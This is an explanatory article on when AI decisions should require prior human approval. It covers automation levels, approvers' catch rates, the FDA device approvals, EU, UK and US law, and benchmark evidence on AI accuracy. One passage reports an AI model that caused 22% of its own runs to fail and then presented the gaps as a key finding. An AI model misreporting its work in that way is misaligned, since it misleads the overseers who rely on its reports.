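# When AI decisions should need human approval, and how the requirement should change with accuracy

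## What an approval requirement is, and why it was the starting rule

An approval requirement is a rule that an AI system's decision takes effect only after a person accepts it. Banks apply the rule to fraud alerts, hospitals to scans, and software companies to the commands that coding agents propose to run. Many people call this "human in the loop", but that phrase can also mean almost any human involvement, so "prior approval" is clearer.

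Many organisations required prior approval when they first let AI systems propose decisions. This costs money because somebody has to read each proposal, and it delays correct decisions. As a system becomes more accurate, approvers spend more of their time reading correct proposals, which is a reason to drop the requirement. But approvers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so an organisation deciding whether to keep the requirement needs to know what share its approvers catch as well as how accurate the AI is.

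### One alert, three kinds of oversight

Suppose a bank's software raises an alert about a £900 card payment to a shop abroad. An AI system examines the account and proposes closing the alert as harmless.

Under prior approval, the alert stays open until an analyst reads the proposal and accepts it. Under monitoring, often called "human on the loop", the AI closes the alert itself while an analyst watches and can stop a closure or switch the system off. Under after-the-fact review, the AI closes the alert and an analyst may check the file later, depending on whether the bank reviews every closure or only a sample.

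In practice, the three arrangements differ in what happens if the analyst does nothing. Under prior approval, the alert stays open and the customer may have to wait. Under monitoring, the closure goes through, so the protection depends on the analyst's attention in the few seconds or minutes available. Under after-the-fact review, the alert is already closed when the analyst looks at it. An analyst who disagrees a week later can reopen it, and the bank learns something about the AI, but the £900 may be gone.

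A bank can also mix these, for example by letting the AI close alerts under £100 on its own and sending the rest to an analyst. Letting some cases go ahead without approval is called selective automation, and passing a case from the AI to a person for a decision is called escalation.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the same bank runs 1,000 alerts through the AI under prior approval and later finds out which ones were fraud. For each alert, the AI proposes closing it or flagging it as fraud, and the analyst accepts or reverses the proposal.

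| What the alert was | What the AI proposed | Alerts | Proposals the analyst reversed | Wrong after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Flag (right) | 86 | 3 | 3 |
| Fraud | Close (wrong) | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Harmless | Close (right) | 864 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless | Flag (wrong) | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| All alerts | | 1,000 | 49 | 39 |

The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real, which here is 100 frauds in 1,000 alerts, or 10%. The AI was wrong 50 times (14 plus 36), so its error rate was 5% and its accuracy was 95%.

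Those two figures mix errors with very different consequences. The miss rate is the share of frauds that the AI wrongly dismissed, 14 of 100, or 14%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flagged, 36 of 900, or 4%. An AI that closed every alert would be 90% accurate on these cases, but its miss rate would be 100%.

The analyst's catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the analyst noticed and stopped, which was 30 of 50, or 60%. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct AI decisions that the analyst changed to wrong ones, which was 19 of 950, or 2%. Even this low rate added many errors because most of the AI's decisions were correct. The analyst removed 30 errors and added 19, so reviewing a thousand proposals reduced the total from 50 to 39. Missed frauds fell only from 14 to 12.

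In ordinary work, nobody can fill in the "what the alert was" column at the time, so a bank can't read the catch rate off a table like this one. It can estimate the rate by planting known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real proposals and counting how many the analyst stops.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were sorting out these arrangements long before banks had AI systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, and their report became famous for a scale of ten levels. In paraphrase:

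1. The person makes the whole decision, and the computer at most carries it out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
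7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Prior approval is level 5, and monitoring is close to level 6. After-the-fact review needs at least level 7, plus somebody who reads the reports, which the scale does not guarantee. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that if the person does nothing, the system goes ahead instead of waiting.

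One weakness of the scale for setting approval rules is that it places a whole system at a single point, as if more automation always meant less human control. Readers have also often treated level 10 as the goal. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In the same year, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage.

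Each stage can therefore have its own approval rule, so the need for a human in the loop should be judged stage by stage. For the £900 payment, the AI might collect the customer's recent transactions and travel history and score the payment for risk without approval, with an analyst checking a sample of scores each month. It might need approval to close the alert, but only monitoring to place a temporary hold on the card, which the bank can lift in seconds.

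Approval at the deciding stage can miss errors made earlier, because the analyst sees only what the earlier stages delivered. If the AI never retrieved the note saying that the customer reported the card stolen, the proposal to close will look reasonable, and a careful analyst may well accept it.

### Why full approval came first

Early deployments required a person to approve every AI decision, for several good reasons. Better accuracy removes fewer of these reasons than one might expect.

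The plainest reason for requiring approval at first was that nobody knew the AI's error rate. A vendor might supply a figure, but it would be based on other customers' cases. Prior approval let an organisation start using the AI anyway, and it could later use the record of acceptances and corrections to estimate the error rate, at least roughly, since approvers are sometimes wrong too. High accuracy removes this reason only once somebody has measured it. Before then, a bank can't easily tell an AI that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

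Unreliable confidence scores were another reason to require approval. Many AI systems give each decision a score meant to show how likely it is to be right. If the scores were reliable, about nine in ten decisions scored at 90% would be right, and a bank could send only the doubtful ones to an analyst. Without reliable scores, the bank cannot tell which decisions are doubtful, so the cautious course is to send them all. A system can become more accurate without its scores becoming more informative, so this reason can still apply after a large improvement in accuracy.

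There was also no record of how the systems failed. An error rate doesn't show whether fifty errors are scattered across a thousand customers, which is a nuisance, or all let through the same trick, which anyone who discovers it can exploit. An organisation can learn this only from actual failures. Higher accuracy is a slight disadvantage here, because a thousand cases supply fifty errors to study at an error rate of 5%, but only one at 0.1%.

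Some actions cannot be undone. Builders of undersea vehicles in the 1970s had this concern, and they kept people in charge of planning and decisions partly because equipment failures at depth were so expensive. It is also why Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks a person by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this setting as deliberately conservative. Greater accuracy makes irreversible errors rarer, which lowers the expected loss, but it does not reduce the damage each error does. That takes a different kind of change, such as holding a payment for an hour before releasing it.

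The best-known story in favour of a human check involves an irreversible action. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, from about 2017, describes how a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, judged the alarm false, partly because five was an oddly small number for an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Petrov could correct the error because he used knowledge from outside the system, which is the most useful thing an approver can contribute.

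The article notes that the story is a single case, and that nobody tells stories about the times warning systems correctly stayed quiet. It also notes that most business errors are recoverable, and predicts that the human advantage will shrink as AI improves. It still gives three reasons for asking a person: the systems are immature, there are too few past observations, and the training data has known flaws. An organisation should expect these reasons to weaken with time, because all three describe a system at an early stage.

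The last reason will still apply however accurate the AI becomes. Someone has to answer for the result. If a bank freezes a customer's account by mistake, someone has to explain why, correct the mistake, and perhaps pay for it. In some fields the law also requires a person. But a person can answer for results without approving each case. A manager can answer for a policy of letting an AI close small alerts, provided the manager has the evidence to defend the policy and the power to withdraw it.

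### Two machines, two roles for the reader

Full approval was a common starting rule but not a universal one. MIT Sloan Management Review conceded that some decisions must be made too quickly to involve a person, and Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS issue fraud findings without human approval. The contrast is better documented in medicine. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, seven weeks apart, two machines for reading medical images and gave people very different roles in each.

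ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology, marks suspicious areas on mammograms. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* entry, dated 26 June 1998, allows it to show the radiologist those areas only after the initial reading. According to an FDA press-office paper (1998), the radiologist reads the films in the usual way, switches on the machine, looks at the marked areas on a monitor, and then checks them again on the original film. ImageChecker could prompt a second look but could not dismiss anything, so its misses did no harm as long as radiologists read as carefully as before.

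FDA relied on the manufacturer's studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and reported that detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It also estimated that readers had overlooked about half of the 20 missed cancers and that the other half had looked benign. A prompt to look again helps mainly with the overlooked ones. If those estimates are right, a gain of nearly eight cancers is close to the most this arrangement could achieve, because readers had overlooked only roughly ten.

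AutoPap, made by NeoPath, examines Pap smears, the slides of cervical cells that laboratories search for cancer and its precursors. It began in a similar supporting role. CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* records that in December 1997 FDA still limited it to rechecking smears that a person had already read as negative. This after-the-fact review was well targeted. AHRQ's *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a US government evidence summary, estimated that the 10 to 15% of slides AutoPap picked out should contain 70 to 80% of the slides with abnormalities that a person had missed.

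NeoPath wanted its AutoPap machine to examine slides first and set some aside without a person reading them. In September 1996, FDA's advisory panel recommended against this and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary reading, according to *In Brief* in The Gray Sheet, a medical-device newsletter. NeoPath then submitted data from about 31,500 slides, as Citeline's *In Brief* reported, and in January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions.

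The device listing *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces the approval of 5 May 1998, which let AutoPap classify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. No person had to approve those results first. However, AutoPap had to send at least 15% of slides for a second manual review, and laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk". The staff running it worked under a qualified supervisor or laboratory director, who was responsible for the process without looking at every slide.

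FDA compared the machine with human readers, and the human standard was modest. AHRQ put the sensitivity of the conventional Pap test, the share of real cases it detects, at 51%, with a range of 37 to 66%. About two-thirds of missed cases arose because the sample did not capture the abnormal cells, so no reader could have found them. AHRQ also noted that none of the AutoPap studies it reviewed had checked the machine's negative results against biopsy or direct examination of the cervix. The evidence in 1998 therefore supported a comparison with human readers better than it supported any claim about how much disease the unread slides contained.

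A later British trial, *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), came closer to settling that. It studied slides from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester and tested two machines. One was FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, which classified 22% of its slides as needing no further review. Those slides contained 3.1% of the cases of moderate or worse precancerous change that the trial detected. A random 22% of slides would have contained about 22% of those cases. Among routine screening samples alone, the figure for FocalPoint was under 1%.

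The trial's disappointing result came from the slides that people did read. Readers whom a machine directed to the suspicious parts of a slide detected 8% fewer of these cases than readers working by hand. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the reader the abnormality, but the reader had not recognised it. The two findings are not directly comparable, because FocalPoint set aside the slides it ranked least suspicious and left people the harder ones, and because the 8% pools two manufacturers' machines. Still, Kitchener and colleagues recommended against machine-assisted reading and judged the unread category very reliable. The NHS screening programme then approved that category for use in its laboratories, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*.

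## Check which decisions the law keeps with a person

The law requires some decisions to stay with a person, regardless of the AI's accuracy or the catch rate, so an organisation should identify these first. The rules differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the American states, and several changed in 2025 and 2026.

### From French profiles to Article 22

The European rule began in France with the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Under that law, no court could use an automated profile of a person as a basis for a decision that judged their behaviour. Public bodies and private firms could use a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision. The law also gave people the right to learn and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

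The EU adopted the looser version. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them if those decisions were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In a 1992 memorandum on the draft, the European Commission had warned that software results look objective, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. But because of the word "solely", the directive did not obviously cover an official who signed whatever the computer proposed.

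Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

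Suppose a bank in the EU handled the thousand fraud alerts described earlier. Freezing an account for a month is probably serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but holding a card for a few minutes probably isn't. Closing an alert usually leaves the customer no worse off, so Article 22 matters mostly for the AI's false alarms and would do little about the 14 frauds it wrongly dismissed. A bank that cares about missed fraud has to find its own reasons for having a person approve dismissals, or look to the separate rules on financial crime.

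### When a score counts as the decision

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU made it much harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having one company compute a score and an employee of another take the decision.

A lender refused a loan after receiving the applicant's credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

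The judges disagreed and held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender had not computed the score and so could not explain it, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it had not made the decision. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

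The legal decision can therefore come before a person signs off. If a bank's AI scores applicants from 0 to 100 and its staff refuse everyone below 40, the score may well be the decision, and a second signature would not help. The judges did not define "draws strongly", so it is unclear how often staff would have to depart from the scores, or how much other evidence they would have to weigh, for the decision to count as theirs.

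### What makes human involvement meaningful

Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities, revised in February 2018, state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automated results without any real influence on them, the decisions still count as solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

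In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement of this kind at Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic.

High accuracy makes it harder to prove that approvers are really deciding. In the earlier example, the analyst accepted 951 of 1,000 proposals. With a better AI, a conscientious analyst might accept 995, and so would one who never opened the files. A low reversal rate is therefore weak evidence either way. An organisation needs other evidence, such as what information approvers see, how long they have, and whether anyone has penalised them for disagreeing. Seeded errors would provide even better evidence, because an approver who stops them is clearly doing more than signing.

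### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of the AI system itself. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, many of which Annex III lists by use, including certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The provider must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

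- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability, Bauer (2026), the founder of a compliance firm, stresses that the Act requires a person who is able to override the AI, not merely someone who is present. Bauer also notes that a regulator can check that the organisation assigned and trained someone, but cannot easily check whether that person could overturn a wrong answer when busy.

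Monitoring can satisfy most of Article 14 without a person approving every decision, provided the person watching has enough time to step in and override the system. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration and border work where it would be disproportionate. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, so the bank's alert system would probably fall outside that entry.

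Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The recitals give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the changes. None describes a change to the wording of Article 14. The regulation allows the Commission to limit the oversight duties for some products, but only where existing product law protects people at least as well.

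The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system that the provider puts on the market before the relevant start date, unless the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If an organisation buys a recruitment system in early 2027, Article 14 may therefore never apply to it unless the provider redesigns the system.

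None of this postpones Article 22, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place. An employer that rejects candidates automatically today still has to comply with them.

### The proposal to change Article 22

A second bill, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. An automated decision could also count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter a great deal in practice, because a lender can nearly always employ a person to read applications, so it is hard to argue that automation is necessary under a strict reading of the word.

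EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the model of a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Work on the wider bill continued, and a June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) contained amendments to fourteen GDPR articles.

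The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary of the main points for a privacy trade body, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. This is consistent with the change to Article 22 still being left out, but doesn't prove it. According to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Until they agree and a new law takes effect, the 2018 text of Article 22 applies.

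### Britain loosens the rule, and American states protect one direction

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation no longer needs to meet one of three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It may generally do so if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Significant automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnicity or religion, remain unlawful unless the organisation meets narrow conditions.

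The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. For most British decisions that fail this test, the organisation now only has to provide the safeguards, whereas an EU organisation would be breaking the law unless an exception applied.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states protect people against particular kinds of refusal by AI. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, forbids firms that review treatment requests from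 using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part.

Suppose an insurer's AI examines 1,000 requests for treatment and proposes granting 900 of them. As these laws are usually read, the 900 can go ahead at once, and clinicians decide the other 100. Clinicians therefore spend their time on the requests where an error may leave a patient without treatment, rather than on those where it would lose the insurer money. California's law also covers delay, so the insurer cannot avoid the law by leaving doubtful requests in a queue.

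California will add a wider rule on 1 January 2027, when regulations from the state's privacy agency will give people rights over automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing and jobs, often including a right to opt out. For some decisions, a business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. The rules do not cover a decision if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. This test is close to the one European authorities set out in 2018, which suggests that an international organisation could design one standard of review for both places.

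### No rule names an accuracy level

None of these laws sets an accuracy level above which human approval is no longer required. Several mention accuracy, but as an additional duty. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tools periodically and revise them to improve accuracy, but even an insurer whose AI was right 99.9% of the time would still need a clinician to make the decision to refuse care.

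In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council held that a public body may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. Officials have to be able to explain to the person how the algorithm reached its result, so greater accuracy would not make it lawful to rely solely on an algorithm that nobody could explain.

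Regulators can tie human review to performance when they approve a particular product, as FDA did with AutoPap. But FDA was judging one machine on one task and had studies to consult. General laws on automated decisions cover matters as different as loans and dismissals, so a single percentage would make little sense for all of them.

### Whether the right should depend on accuracy

A law can reasonably require a human decision regardless of the AI's accuracy if the requirement is not mainly meant to reduce errors. An AI that refuses someone a loan has judged them by their resemblance to other borrowers. On one view, the applicant is owed a decision by someone who can consider their own circumstances and answer for the result. That claim is equally strong whether the AI is right 90% or 99% of the time.

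Defenders of this right also argue that even an accurate AI treats some people wrongly. At 99% accuracy, 100,000 decisions include 1,000 wrong ones, and the people affected aren't helped by the AI being right about everyone else. This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because human decision-makers also treat people wrongly, and perhaps more of them.

Discretion is a better argument for human approval. Accuracy measures how often the AI gives the answer the rules prescribe, but a person can see when the rules should not apply. Suppose a borrower missed three payments while in hospital. An AI could correctly identify the missed payments, apply the lender's policy and refuse the loan. Making the AI more accurate would not change that outcome, but a loan officer might make an exception. The argument works only if the loan officer has the power to make exceptions and sometimes uses it.

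Critics reply that a routine signature provides none of these things. An approver who spends a minute on a file does not hear from the applicant and may not know about the hospital stay. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, partly because human decision-makers can also be opaque and biased. Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

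When people can get an explanation and appeal, human reviewers can focus on decisions that someone has reason to think are wrong. The applicant can supply facts missing from the file, and the reviewer has a specific complaint to examine. The Court of Justice strengthened this kind of protection in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

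Appeals help only people who know about the decision and can act in time. Michigan's MiDAS system made tens of thousands of unemployment fraud findings between 2013 and 2015. People could appeal, but many never saw the notices because the agency had sent them to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system had made alone and found 93% of them wrong.

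If a decision is easy to reverse and the person affected will certainly hear about it, an explanation and a quick appeal probably protect them better than routine human sign-off, and cost less. A person should make the decision before it takes effect if the harm would be immediate or hard to undo, as with refusing urgent treatment, or if many of those affected are unlikely to appeal.

An organisation can make this choice only where the law allows it. The table groups the main cases as of December 2026. If a decision fits more than one row, the strictest one applies, and sector-specific rules may add further requirements.

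| Legal position | Decisions | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | EU: decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, where no exception applies | Yes |
| Approval required | EU: acting on a remote biometric match, which two people must confirm, with some police and border exceptions | From 2 December 2027 |
| Approval required | UK: significant decisions using sensitive data, unless narrow conditions apply | Yes |
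| Required only for adverse decisions | California and Texas: refusing care as not medically necessary | Yes |
| Left to the organisation, with human review on request | EU: significant decisions under the contract or consent exception; UK: most other significant decisions | Yes |
| Left to the organisation | Decisions with no significant effect on a person, such as closing a duplicate security alert | No general rule |

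## Measure the AI's accuracy on the work it will do

For decisions that the law leaves to the organisation, the next step is to find out how often the AI is wrong. Published tests give a rough idea of what to expect from current models, but results vary so much between kinds of work that an organisation has to run its own test before it stops requiring human approval.

### Current models on long professional tasks

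Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks typical of its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

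That doesn't mean 65% of the work was usable. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could process, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have approved it.

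In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks in November, and none of them met the standard for employees either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, so a model can top a general ranking and still need someone to check its work.

Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That accuracy is probably good enough for charts, because whoever uses a bad one will notice. It would be a poor standard for closing fraud alerts, since people rarely look at a closed alert again.

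The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from a best score of 2.5% when the index came out. Anthropic has released newer models since July, so the figure is probably higher now, but it would have to be much higher before a client could stop checking the work.

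The accuracy of AI agents at OpenAI varied so widely across three kinds of work that an average would not describe any of them. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers use AI agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

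*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity, built with 14 specialist partners. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. An organisation should look for the published test closest to its own work, such as ALERT-BENCH for security alerts or AMLBench for money laundering, and treat even that test's results as a first guess at the AI's accuracy.

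### From half the time to 99% of the time

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

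This is very fast progress, but a model with a one-week horizon still fails half of week-long tasks. An organisation that wants to drop approval needs to know how short a task must be for failures to be rare.

Tasks must be much shorter for an AI to complete them reliably than for it to complete them half the time, because a long task has more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, meaning it completes 40-hour tasks half the time, and it runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of getting through any one hour without such a mistake is then 98.3%, because 0.983 multiplied by itself 40 times is about 0.5. It would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks of 35 minutes or less.

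METR uses a different curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that it relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. On such a curve, shortening a task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Suppose the same model completes 8-hour tasks 80% of the time. Cutting the task from 40 hours to 8 then raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. Cutting it by a factor of five again, to 96 minutes, raises them to 16:1, and they reach 99:1 at about 12 minutes.

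| Success rate | Failures in 1,000 tasks | Task length if the risk is the same every hour | Task length on a METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 200 | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

Nobody should rely on the bottom row for a real model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape at that end. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs than 2-minute tasks. If so, a model that fails 3% of 30-minute tasks may fail nearly 3% of 2-minute tasks, and splitting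 the work into smaller pieces won't make it reliable.

The 50% figures are uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time. The trend is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a given model can do a given job today.

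METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and mostly involve software. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

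In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimated the gap between benchmarks and real work. At 80% success, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave the leading model of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gap was smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because the benchmark side is an extrapolation and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if the true gap is only tenfold, an organisation that sets its approval rules from a benchmark would badly misjudge which tasks the AI can do alone.

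METR found that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate can therefore include tasks that the AI nearly always gets right. An organisation that can identify these tasks in advance may be able to stop requiring approval for them.

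### Why one accuracy figure misleads

An AI that closed all of the bank's thousand alerts would have been 90% accurate, and accuracy is even more misleading when real cases are rarer. If 10 cases in 10,000 are frauds, an AI that dismisses every case is 99.9% accurate but misses all 10 frauds.

Compare it with an AI that finds nine of the ten frauds but wrongly flags 100 harmless cases.

| | Dismisses everything | Finds nine frauds |
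|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Miss rate | 100% (10 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 1% (100 of 9,990) |
| Dismissals that are right | 99.9% (9,990 of 10,000) | 99.99% (9,890 of 9,891) |
| Flags that are right | No flags | 8% (9 of 109) |

The less accurate AI is the useful one, even though it makes 101 errors and the other makes 10. A bank would prefer it because an analyst can review its 109 flags in a few days, while reviewing all 10,000 cases would be impractical.

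An organisation should ask a vendor for the AI's miss rate, its false alarm rate, the share of its dismissals that are right, and the share of its flags that are right. Any one of these figures can look good even when the AI performs badly. The useless AI raises no false alarms and 99.9% of its dismissals are correct, but its miss rate is 100%.

Reliability matters because an approval rule usually applies to one kind of decision at a time. In this example, a bank might let the AI dismiss cases without approval, since only one dismissal in 9,891 is wrong, as long as the bank can bear the loss from that one fraud. It could not let the same AI freeze accounts without approval, because 92% of the customers the AI flags have done nothing wrong.

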